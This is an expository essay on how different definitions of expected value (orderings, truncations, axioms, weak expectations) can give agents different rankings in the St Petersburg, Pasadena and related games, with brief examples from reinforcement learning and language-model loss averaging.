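# When equally reasonable definitions of expected value give an agent different goals

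## Expected value and the choices inside its definition

Expected value is the probability-weighted average of the values that an uncertain quantity can take. The idea goes back to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two gamblers should split the stakes of an unfinished game. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is now to take the option with the highest expected value. Economists and philosophers apply this rule to people, and engineers build it into software agents. In most problems, the probabilities and values determine the expected value of each option. In some, several reasonable ways of taking the average give different numbers, and the best option under one is not the best under another.

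### One number for each policy

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates its use with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has something to carry, which has utility 5 in any weather. Without it, the walk has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Multiply each utility by its probability and add:

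- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. With finitely many outcomes and ordinary probabilities, the expected value is unique, and the products add up to the same total in any order or grouping. Rescaling the utilities changes the totals but not the choice. For example, doubling every utility and adding 3 turns 5 and 4 into 13 and 11, so taking the umbrella still has the higher expected value.

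An agent that acts many times needs a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it may meet. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer assigns each step a number called the reward, and the agent's utility for a whole history is some total of its rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual total, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. This is called discounting, and it gives later rewards smaller weights, usually so that their sum is finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, and to 10 with γ = 0.9. The expected return of a policy is the average of these totals over all the histories that might follow from it, weighted by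 their probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how much of what people mean by a goal fits this form. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all of it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) gives the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Different goals from the same utilities

Subramani and colleagues define an objective specification as anything that lets one rank the policies available to an agent, with every pair comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar test, in which a reward function captures someone's preferences if it ranks agents in the same order as those preferences do. A goal, in this sense, is a ranking of policies, so two objectives are the same goal if and only if they produce the same ranking, regardless of how similar their formulas look.

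Usually an agent's goal changes because its utilities change. In a second version of the umbrella problem, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks the outcomes in the same order but sets their utilities at 8 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 4 for a dry walk with it and 2 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. This change is unsurprising, since the new utilities describe a walker who minds the rain less.

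The ranking of acts can flip even when the utilities and probabilities stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, divides that theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", the rule that combines the two functions into a value for each act. Two designers who agree on what is good and what is likely can still build agents that act differently if they choose different aggregation norms.

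### Sums that never end

Reasonable definitions of expected value can't disagree about the umbrella problem because it has only a few outcomes. They also agree when there are infinitely many outcomes but utility is bounded. If every utility is between −10 and 10, for example, the average must be too. Utility is bounded in the setting of Subramani and colleagues because they assume finitely many states and actions. The rewards therefore have some largest size M, and no discounted total can exceed M/(1 − γ) in size. The definitions can disagree only when there are infinitely many outcomes and utility is unbounded, meaning that it has no finite limit above, below or both.

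To see what goes wrong, multiply each utility by its probability as before and sort the products by sign. Let P be the total of the positive products and N the total size of the negative ones. Each of these has a definite value, finite or infinite, whatever the order of addition, because a running total that never falls either levels off or passes every limit. The difficulty lies in subtracting one from the other. MIT's *Discrete Random Variables and Their Expectations* (2018), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes four cases:

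| P | N | Expected value | Effect of reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | P − N | none |
| infinite | finite | +∞ | none |
| finite | infinite | −∞ | none |
| infinite | infinite | undefined | the limit may change or cease to exist |

When P and N are both finite, the sum converges absolutely, so it has the same finite value in every order. The MIT lecture notes define expected value as the sum of the products "whenever the sum is well defined", which includes the two cases where only one of P and N is infinite. Delman (2013), in the course note *Mathematical Expectation*, requires absolute convergence and leaves everything else undefined, arguing that addition should not depend on order and that the useful theorems about expectation rely on rearranging terms. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, adopt the same condition and mention the case of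 one infinite part only in a footnote. These two versions of the textbook definition can give an agent different rankings. Under the MIT definition, a policy with expected value +∞ beats every policy with a finite value, whereas under Delman's its expected value is undefined and it can't be ranked.

### The St Petersburg game

The best-known gamble with one infinite part is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n units. The probability of that is 1/2^n, so every possible outcome contributes exactly 1 to the expected value:

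(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ∞

Every payoff is finite. The player wins 2 half the time and at most 4 three-quarters of the time. Yet an agent that maximizes expected value should give up any finite amount to play once.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728 and proposed that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If the worth of a sum grows only as its square root, Cramer's version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on, is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, reached a similar answer with logarithms and published it in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes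 can make up for the diminishing worth of money. Against Cramer's square root, prizes of 4^n coins are enough, since the square root of 4^n is 2^n. Modern versions therefore state the payoffs directly in utility, and the sum diverges again.

Hájek and Smithson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call the St Petersburg paradox contagious. If a policy has any nonzero chance of leading to a genuine St Petersburg game, its expected value is infinite, because even a trillionth of infinity is infinite. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank has unlimited funds. He may be right about banks, but an agent that works with probabilities can ignore the game only if it is certain that he is right. An agent that never assigns probability zero to a strange possibility could therefore find that a great many of its policies have infinite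 expected value.

All those policies then tie. Ord (2025) observes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the usual number system has only one positive infinite value, +∞, so the St Petersburg game, a one-half chance of playing it and a version with every prize doubled all have the same expected value. An agent that ranks options by that value is indifferent between playing the game and tossing a coin for the chance to play it, which is hard to defend. Ord adds that popular workarounds, such as bounded utility, also change how an agent ranks ordinary finite options.

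### Riemann's theorem

When P and N are both infinite, the gamble has no expected value, finite or infinite. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent plays the St Petersburg game or has to pay the game's prizes to someone else. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives infinitely many terms of +1/2 and infinitely many of −1/2. If the agent adds them alternately, starting with +1/2, the running total switches between 1/2 and 0 forever.

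Other gambles have products that shrink towards zero, and these are more treacherous, because the running total can settle on a perfectly ordinary number. The standard example is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

The running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, 0.783, and they approach 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. Such a sum is called conditionally convergent. In his rearrangement theorem, Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that reordering the terms of any conditionally convergent sum can make it converge to any number, or diverge to +∞ or −∞.

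A short calculation shows the effect. Use the same terms, but let two negative ones follow each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

The rearranged series contains every term of the original exactly once, but its sum is half as large. Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it turns 1 − 1/2 into 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 into 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 into 1/10. The result is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − ..., which is the original series with every term halved, so it converges to about 0.347.

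Riemann's proof shows how to reorder the terms of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … so that they sum to any chosen number. To reach 1.5, we add positive terms until the total passes it, which gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 = 1.533. We then subtract negative terms until the total falls below 1.5, which gives 1.533 − 1/2 = 1.033. Adding the positive terms from 1/7 to 1/15 brings the total to 1.522, so we subtract 1/4 and continue in the same way. We can always cross 1.5 again because the positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite total. The total converges to 1.5 because each crossing misses by no more than the last term used, and the terms shrink toward zero. The method fails for an absolutely convergent sum because the remaining terms soon add up to too little to move the total far.

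These terms are the probability-weighted payoffs of the Pasadena game, a gamble that Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies, accepting the gamble or taking 0.5 units for certain. If the terms are added in their original order, the gamble is worth 0.693 and the agent accepts it. If they are reordered so that two losses follow every gain, the gamble is worth 0.347 and the agent takes the certain payment. The agent's utilities and beliefs are the same in both calculations.

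Rewards that arrive over time make such a clash easier to miss, because we have to sum over time steps as well as outcomes. Suppose that outcome n has probability 1/2^n, and that in outcome n the agent gains 2^n units at step n and loses them again at step n + 1. If we total the rewards within each history first, every history comes to 0, so the expected value is 0. If we take the expected reward at each step first, step 1 gives +1 and every later step gives 0, because an expected gain of 1 cancels an expected loss of 1, so the expected value is 1. According to the MIT notes, swapping two summations is safe when all the terms are nonnegative or the whole sum converges absolutely, but can fail otherwise. Neither condition holds here. An agent offered a sure 0.5 instead would accept it if its designer totaled the rewards within each history first, and decline it if its designer took the expected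 reward at each step first.

### Finite problems with more than one average

All these reversals come from an infinite sum that has no value independent of the order of its terms, and they disappear if there are finitely many outcomes or the utilities are bounded. Even then, definitions of expected value can disagree for a different reason: the description of the problem may not specify what to average over or which probabilities to use.

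Language model training offers a small example. These models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training tries to lower a number called the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a case with two answers, one with 5 tokens and a total loss of 14, the other with 10 tokens and a total loss of 19. Averaging within each answer and then across the two gives a loss of (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35, while averaging over all 15 tokens at once gives 33/15 = 2.2. A second model with a loss of 2.3 on every token would average 2.3 by either method, so it is better than the first if answers count equally but worse if tokens do. In practice, training uses the loss to adjust a model, and averaging by answer gives each token in the short answer twice as much influence on that adjustment as a token in the long one. According to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), neither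 method is fully satisfactory. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists this choice among those that the written equation omits but that change what the model learns.

Newcomb's problem is an older case with only four possible payoffs and no infinite sum. A predictor who is right 90% of the time offers an agent a closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so if utility equals dollars, the closed box alone is worth $900,000 and both boxes are worth $101,000. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the million is already there. Since the act can't change that probability, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the probability is. The two definitions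 recommend opposite acts because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the closed box. They agree when each act and state together settle the outcome and the choice carries no such evidence, as with the umbrella and the rain.

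## Changing the order in which outcomes are summed

The choice between the Pasadena game and a sure 0.5 units showed that the order of addition can decide what an agent does. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, adapted the game from the St Petersburg game by making gains and losses alternate. The rules don't specify an order for adding up the payoffs, so an agent that needs a single number has to get an order from somewhere else or find a way to do without one. Philosophers disagree about where the order should come from. One way to test their proposals is to describe the same gamble differently and check whether its value changes.

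### The game and its many sums

The tosses work as in the St Petersburg game, but if the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Payoff | +2 | −2 | +2.67 | −4 | +6.40 | −10.67 |
| Probability × payoff | +1 | −1/2 | +1/3 | −1/4 | +1/5 | −1/6 |

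The player wins two times in three, and three times in four the amount won or lost is only 2 units. But the rarer payoffs grow almost as fast as their probabilities shrink. When each payoff is multiplied by its probability, the 2^n in the payoff cancels the 1/2^n in the probability. The resulting series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ..., sums to ln 2, or about 0.693, when its terms are added in toss order.

An agent can reorder the outcomes systematically by adding p gains, then q losses, then the next p gains, and so on. The total then depends only on the ratio of p to q. This follows from the fact that, for large N, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N is very close to ln N + c, where c is a constant of about 0.577. After m rounds the agent has added pm gains and qm losses.

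- The losses are 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/(2qm). This is half of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(qm), so it comes to about ½ ln(qm) + ½c.
- The gains are 1 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(2pm − 1). This is the full sum up to 1/(2pm) without its even terms, so it comes to about ln(2pm) + c − ½ ln(pm) − ½c, or ln 2 + ½ ln(pm) + ½c.

When we subtract the losses from the gains, both m and c drop out:

value = ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q)

An agent that can have 0.5 units for certain will therefore choose as follows.

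| Gains, then losses, in each round | Value of the game | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 1.386 | the game |
| 2, 1 | 1.040 | the game |
| 1, 1 (toss order) | 0.693 | the game |
| 3, 4 | 0.549 | the game |
| 2, 3 | 0.490 | the sure 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0.347 | the sure 0.5 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | the sure 0.5 |

*Value without Absolute Convergence* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2011) opens with the example of the order with two gains to each loss. The running totals after each of the first three rounds are 0.833, 0.926 and 0.962, and they climb toward 1.040. The choice flips at about 0.68 gains per loss, a ratio with no special meaning in the game.

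The value grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of gains to losses, so extreme values need extremely lopsided orders. To value the game at 100 units, an agent would have to add about 2 × 10^86 gains for every loss. But an order with two losses for every gain is already enough to reverse the choice, and it is harder to dismiss as a trick.

### Nover and Hájek's dropped cards

Nover and Hájek argue against summing in toss order, which looks like the natural choice because the outcomes come up in that order. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, someone has written the payoff for each possible outcome on a separate card. The cards are stacked in toss order, with the payoff for a first heads on toss 1 at the top. The stack falls on the floor and the cards end up in a different order. Each outcome still has the same payoff, so the game has not changed, but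 an agent that adds up the products in the order of the cards may now get a different total.

The accident changes the total only if there is no limit to how far cards move, as when they are rearranged so that two losses follow every gain. Moving a million cards and leaving the rest in place has no effect, because the running total is the same as before once it has passed the last card that moved. Even if every card moves, the total stays the same as long as none moves more than, say, ten places. The story therefore needs an infinite stack, but the game already has infinitely many outcomes. Sprenger and Heesen, who agree that no order is privileged, print the payoffs in a row with no first entry, so a reader has to decide where to begin. The losses run off to the left and the gains to the right: ..., −4, −2, 2, 8/3, 32/5, ...

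Nover and Hájek conclude that the game has no expected value, and that this is a serious problem for decision theory because the theory gives no guidance where we want it. They also reject avoiding the problem by restricting the theory to finitely many states or to bounded utilities.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares the Pasadena game with a sure payoff of 100. If the game has no expected value, a rule that ranks options by expected value can't compare the two, so it permits either. But the game pays more than 100 only when the first heads comes on toss 11, 13, 15 or a later odd toss, which happens about once in 1,500 plays. The rule also permits an agent to accept a sure loss of 100 to avoid playing, although the player loses more than that only about once in 770 plays. On this view, relabelling can't change the game's value, because it has none, but the agent gets no guidance even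 when the choice looks easy.

Computer scientists meet the same gamble when they analyze programs that make random choices. *A Weakest Pre-Expectation Semantics for Mixed-Sign Expectations* (2017) considers a short program that starts a counter x at 1 and keeps adding 1 until a coin toss ends the loop. The quantity of interest is (−2)^x/x, the Pasadena payoff with every sign reversed. Its expected value depends on the order of the terms, so the paper adds a mechanism that records whether an expectation converges absolutely. The paper treats the lack of an expected value as a property of the program that an analyst needs to know.

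Vivian (2006), in *Considering the Pasadena "Paradox"*, argues from theory and simulation that the game is no paradox and creates no inconsistency in decision theory. Sprenger and Heesen report that the average payoff over many simulated plays is typically close to ln 2, which gives some support to that value. They add, however, that the average never settles down. If the plays continue forever, it will almost certainly take arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. A simulation can't show this because it stops after finitely many plays.

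### Baker's defense of order

Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, argues that decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts about the Pasadena game, rather than none. He also argues that the theory should be sensitive to order.

Part of this disagreement is about the definition of expected value. If an expected value exists only when the sum converges absolutely, as Sprenger and Heesen require, the game has none, and Nover and Hájek are right that the theory gives no verdict on it. If any convergent sum of the products counts, every real number is an expected value of the game, and Baker's description is the better one. An agent using the first definition can't rank the two options, while one that uses the second and chooses an order of summation can, though another agent with a different order may rank them differently.

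An agent could sum the outcomes in the order of the tosses. Dropping the cards wouldn't change this order, because toss 1 still comes before toss 2 wherever the cards lie. A change in the device that picks the outcome is harder to handle, even if every payoff and probability stays the same. A second game uses a series of biased coins. At each step, a coin determines whether the game stops, and if it does, the player receives the payoff for that step.

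| Step | Chance of stopping, if the game gets this far | Overall probability | Payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/8 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/64 | −10.67 | −1/6 |
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/256 | −32 | −1/8 |

The later steps continue the pattern of one gain followed by two losses. The two games are identically distributed, meaning that each payoff has the same probability in both. Someone who saw only the payoffs, however many, could not tell which game was producing them. But an agent that adds in order of time values the first game at 0.693 and the second at 0.347. It would choose the first game over a sure 0.5, but a sure 0.5 over the second. It would also give up 0.3 units to switch from the second game to the first, although switching would not change the probability of any payoff.

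A defender of toss order could reply that time matters. Lauwers and Vallentyne, who give the most careful version of this idea, argue that when value is spread over locations with a natural structure, only sums that respect the structure count. Days have an order and definite distances between them. Suppose a person has always lived and always will. Starting today, the days are worth 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and going back from yesterday they were worth −1/2, −1/4, −1/6 and so on. If we start with today and extend the period by one day in each direction at a time, the total approaches ln 2. If we add two past days for every future day, it approaches 0.347. Lauwers and Vallentyne rule out the second method because it stretches the period further in one direction than in the other. On their view, people have no natural order, so a conditionally convergent sum over people has no definite value.

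This helps less with the Pasadena game than it seems to. The immortal's days contain the value being summed, whereas the tosses only select a payoff, which the player receives once, after the coin lands heads. For risky options, Lauwers and Vallentyne apply their method only to the probabilities and payoffs, not to the device that picks the outcome. An agent could still insist on summing in toss order, but it would then care how a gamble works as well as what the gamble might pay.

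### Gwiazda's order of size

The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda also rejects summing outcomes in the order a game produces them. He proposes adding the products in increasing order of the size of the payoff, whether it is a gain or a loss. In the Pasadena game the sizes in toss order are 2, 2, 2.67, 4, 6.40, 10.67 and so on, which never decrease, so his rule gives ln 2, the same answer as summing in toss order. Shuffling the cards or changing the device doesn't affect the result, so the rule also gives ln 2 for the game with biased coins, which has the same payoffs with the same probabilities. An agent that follows the rule would play either game rather than take the sure 0.5.

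However, relabelling the utility scale by moving its zero can matter under Gwiazda's rule, because the position of the zero determines whether a payoff is large or small in size. Moving the zero makes no difference in ordinary problems such as the umbrella choice.

In one gamble from the previous section, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays the St Petersburg game or has to pay out its prizes. The payoffs are +2 and −2, +4 and −4, +8 and −8, and so on. If the agent adds payoffs from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and adds those of equal size together, each pair cancels and the gamble is worth 0. Raising every payoff by 1 changes the pairs to +3 and −1, +5 and −3, +9 and −7, +17 and −15, and so on. The loss in each pair is now smaller than the gain, so the agent has to add it first. The running total falls to 0.3125 after the loss in the third pair and rises to 0.875 after the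 gain, then falls to 0.406 and rises to 0.938 with the fourth pair. It never converges, because it keeps swinging between values close to 1/2 and values close to 1.

The agent would prefer the original gamble to a sure loss of 0.25, but adding one unit to every outcome of both options leaves the agent unable to rank them. The Pasadena game does not have this problem because its products shrink toward zero and its payoffs soon lie far apart. Adding one unit to each of its payoffs produces what Nover and Hájek call the Altadena game, and raises the value under Gwiazda's rule from 0.693 to 1.693, as it should. The rule therefore works for the game it was designed for, but as a general definition of expected value it depends on a zero point that is arbitrary in most theories of utility.

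### What the usual axioms permit

Expected utility is usually derived from axioms, a few rules of consistency that an agent's preferences obey. This approach needs no order of addition, but a standard set of such axioms doesn't fix a value for the Pasadena game either. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports Terrence Fine's 2008 result that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with these axioms. An agent can value the Pasadena game at 0.693, 12 or −1,000 without violating any of them.

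This is possible, roughly, because such axioms relate gambles to mixtures of other gambles. If the Pasadena game is worth 12, for example, then a one-half chance of playing it and a one-half chance of nothing must be worth 6. But no mixture of finitely many ordinary gambles produces the Pasadena game, so the axioms don't fix its value. They only require the agent to use the value it chooses consistently whenever the game is part of another gamble.

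Fine's result is a more serious problem than Riemann's theorem. Riemann's theorem gives an agent many totals to choose from, but each comes from adding the game's own products in some order. Under Fine's result, the agent doesn't need to add anything. Two agents with the same utilities and probabilities can satisfy every axiom and still make opposite choices between the game and a sure 0.5. Each can assign the game one value and keep it however the game is relabelled, but neither has a reason for the value it picked.

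Some of the permitted values are plainly bad. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, yet the axioms allow an agent to prefer the Pasadena game. Hájek and Nover treat this as a reductio of the standard theory and ask for new axioms. Sprenger and Heesen call this result "arguably weird". Hájek and Nover had suggested in an earlier paper, *Perplexing expectations*, that further preference axioms might give the Pasadena game a definite value. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) responds to Fine by tying the value of one play to the long-run payoff of many, which yields the game's "weak expectation" of ln 2.

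### The alternating St Petersburg game

Baker regards a different game as the real paradox. In the alternating St Petersburg game the payoffs keep their full size and only the signs alternate. In one version, a first heads on toss n pays (−2)^n, so the player loses 2, wins 4, loses 8, wins 16, and so on. Every product is −1 or +1:

−1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − ...

In toss order, the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Gwiazda's rule gives the same sequence, since the payoffs also grow with each toss. No other order gives a finite value either, because each step changes the total by a full unit. Taking two gains for every loss sends the total to +∞, and taking two losses for every gain sends it to −∞. Someone who thinks toss order is the right order for the Pasadena game can give that game a value, but not this one. This is why Baker considers the game genuinely paradoxical, and it counts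 against any attempt to solve these problems by choosing an order.

Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, nevertheless derives a value for it, and does so without adding up a series. He starts from a set of orthodox axioms, including that an agent can compare any two gambles. He also assumes stochastic dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to exceed every payoff level and more likely to exceed some level. That assumption alone rules out a preference for the Pasadena game over the Altadena game. Then he adds two principles of symmetry:

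- Shifting all utilities by the same amount, or stretching them all by the same positive factor, leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.
- Turning every utility into its negative reverses the ranking.

The argument uses the fact that the alternating game, G, contains a copy of itself. Half the time the first toss is heads and the player loses 2. Otherwise the tossing starts again, and the rest of the game is G with every payoff multiplied by −2.

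Suppose that G is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying all the payoffs by −2 reverses the comparison, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure 1. G is a one-half chance of −2 and a one-half chance of the multiplied game, so it is worse than a one-half chance of −2 and a one-half chance of 1. That gamble has an expected value of −1/2, so G is worse than a sure −1/2, which contradicts the assumption. Supposing that G is worse than a sure −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. Since the agent can compare any two gambles, G must be as good as a sure −1/2. This value is halfway between the two running totals, although the proof doesn't use them.

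Goodsell's route to the Pasadena game takes one more assumption, a form of continuity. It says that a comparison that holds for every gamble in a sequence also holds for the gamble they approach, where the distance between gambles is the expected size of the difference in payoff. He first makes the losses of the Pasadena game slightly larger. The loss on toss 2 grows from 2 to 4, the loss on toss 4 from 4 to 5.33, and in general a loss of 2^n/n becomes 2^n/(n − 1). He calls the result the Highland Park game. The expected cost of these changes is

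(1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + (1/5 − 1/6) + ... = ln 2

Every term in brackets is positive, so this sum has the same value in any order. The Highland Park game is therefore worth ln 2 less than the Pasadena game. In the Highland Park game, each loss is twice as large as the gain on the toss before it and half as likely. Goodsell shows that these gains and losses balance, so the Highland Park game is worth 0 and the Pasadena game is worth ln 2.

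Relabelling doesn't change these values, because Goodsell's axioms apply only to the probabilities of payoffs. The game with biased coins is also worth ln 2, and an agent that accepts the axioms should play either version rather than take a sure 0.5. Hájek had already noticed that several other proposals lead to ln 2, and he called this agreement a "hexangulation" argument. Some of the agreement is less impressive than the number of proposals suggests, since Gwiazda's ordering and Goodsell's symmetries both treat gains and losses of equal size alike. Still, Goodsell's principles are easier to defend than a choice of order, because they take something already true of every gamble with an ordinary expected value and extend it to gambles without one.

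Goodsell proves that the symmetry principles are consistent with his other axioms but don't follow from them, so an agent can consistently reject the principles and value the games differently. Luc Lauwers showed in 2016 that, given the other axioms, the assumption that any two gambles are comparable is unacceptable in constructive mathematics, which recognizes only what someone can explicitly construct. Goodsell's proofs thus show how an agent should treat these two games, but they don't provide a procedure for ranking every gamble it might meet.

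## Cutting off large payoffs and rare outcomes

Goodsell's axioms assign values to particular games, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar gamble needs a procedure. An obvious candidate is truncation, which leaves out part of the gamble, such as its largest payoffs or least likely outcomes, so that the rest has an ordinary expected value. The agent can use that value, or it can shrink the omitted part and see what the value approaches. Either way, the decision about what to leave out can reverse the agent's choice, just as the order of summation did.

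### Payoffs inside a growing window

In 2014 Easwaran proposed calculating a gamble's expected value from only the payoffs between −M and M, then letting M grow. If the result approaches a limit, that limit is the gamble's principal value. Meacham notes in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that the principal value equals the expected value whenever a gamble has one. The Pasadena game's principal value is ln 2, or about 0.693, because its outcomes are added in toss order as M grows.

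The Cauchy distribution shows how much can depend on the shape of the window. It is a gamble that can pay any number v, positive or negative, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). Its graph is a single hump, symmetric about 0, and half of all results fall between −1 and 1. It looks like a gamble worth exactly 0. But Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, points out that it has no expected value. For a continuous gamble, the expected value is an integral instead of a sum, and the gains up to M contribute

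∫₀^M v/(π(1 + v²)) dv = ln(1 + M²)/(2π)

This is 1.47 when M is 100 and 4.40 when M is a million, and it grows without limit. The losses contribute the same amount with a minus sign, so the total is infinity minus infinity.

Now let the window run from −M to cM, where c is a fixed positive number. The expected value inside it is

[ln(1 + c²M²) − ln(1 + M²)]/(2π)

When M is large, the 1s become negligible and the expression approaches ln(c²)/(2π), or (ln c)/π. The gamble is then worth 0 when c = 1 and 0.22 when c = 2. An agent choosing between the gamble and a certain 0.1 units takes the 0.1 units if its window is symmetric. It takes the gamble if c is greater than 1.37, as it is when the window reaches twice as far up as down.

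Both windows eventually include every payoff, and both give the usual answer for every gamble with a finite expected value, so the two agents would make the same choices in any ordinary problem.

Goodsell's principle that negating every utility reverses the ranking favors the even window, where c = 1. Negating every utility leaves the Cauchy gamble unchanged, so under this principle an agent that prefers the gamble to a sure 0 would also have to prefer a sure 0 to the gamble. Any other value of c violates the principle. But someone who rejects the principle has no reason left to think that 0 is a better answer than 0.22.

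Like Gwiazda's order of size, a symmetric window depends on where zero is on the utility scale. It gives the coin toss between playing the St Petersburg game and paying out its prizes a value of 0, but gives it no value if every payoff rises by 1. Wilkinson gives a moral version of this worry. If payoffs measure the total value of all lives, then some extra happy people in ancient Egypt would add the same amount to every outcome of every option. It would be absurd for that to change which option is best today.

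Easwaran therefore gives a gamble a principal value only if adding a constant to every payoff raises the value by that constant. Meacham states the test using the gamble's tails, which are its very large gains and losses. Let T(x) be x multiplied by the probability that the payoff's absolute value exceeds x. The tails are stable if, for some small step ε, the difference between T(M − ε) and T(M + ε) goes to zero as M grows.

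- For the Cauchy distribution, T(x) approaches 2/π, about 0.64, so a small step makes almost no difference and the value of 0 stands.
- For the coin toss between playing and paying, T(x) climbs from 1 to 2 between one prize and the next, then drops back to 1. The gamble fails the test and gets no value.

An agent that follows the rule therefore can't tell whether that coin toss is better than a sure loss of 0.25, even though the toss's gains and losses match exactly. Meacham exempts gambles whose truncated values grow to infinity, such as St Petersburg, and finds the extended rule plausible. But he concedes that a principled argument for it is hard to find, and reports that Easwaran said he was agnostic for lack of one.

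### The average over many plays

Easwaran's earlier proposal, in *Strong and weak expectations*, starts from repeated play instead of a window. It builds on two theorems about gambles with a finite expected value. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, state them roughly as follows.

- The weak law of large numbers: choose any margin, such as 0.01. As the number of plays grows, the probability that their average is within that margin of the expected value approaches 1.
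- The strong law of large numbers: with probability 1, the running average in a single endless series of plays converges to the expected value.

The weak law concerns the average after a number of plays fixed in advance. It allows the average to move far away occasionally, as long as this is unlikely at any given moment. The strong law rules out such excursions in the long run.

Easwaran used the weak law to define a gamble's weak expectation as the number, if there is one, that its averages approach in the weak sense. A similar definition based on the strong law would not give finite values to any more gambles than expected value does, because, as Vallentyne and Lauwers note, a gamble has a finite strong expectation only if it already has a finite expected value.

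The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 but no strong one, so a player's prospects depend on whether she can choose when to stop. Suppose each play costs 10 units. A player who commits in advance to a huge number of plays will almost certainly lose about 9.3 units per play. But Easwaran, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a player who may quit at any time can almost certainly make as much profit as she likes, whatever the price. She can stop when the running average of her payoffs rises far enough above the price, as it eventually will.

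Whether a gamble has a weak expectation depends on T(x). In N plays, one payoff of size N moves the average by a full unit, and the expected number of payoffs larger than N is N times the probability of each, which is T(N). In the Pasadena game, a payoff larger than a million requires a first heads on toss 25 or later, and the chance of at least one in a million plays is about 6%. For a billion plays and a payoff above a billion, it is about 3%. The chance falls slowly toward zero as the number of plays grows, and without such a payoff the average is very likely to be near ln 2. Vallentyne and Lauwers give the general theorem that a gamble has a weak expectation if and only if both T(x) goes to zero, a condition they call thin tails, and its symmetrically truncated expected values approach a limit, which is then the weak expectation.

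The Cauchy distribution fails this test because T(x) approaches 0.64 instead of zero. However long the series, the chance that at least one payoff exceeds the number of plays in absolute value is about 47%. The average of a million plays has the same distribution as a single play, so the agent can't learn what the gamble is worth by averaging more plays.

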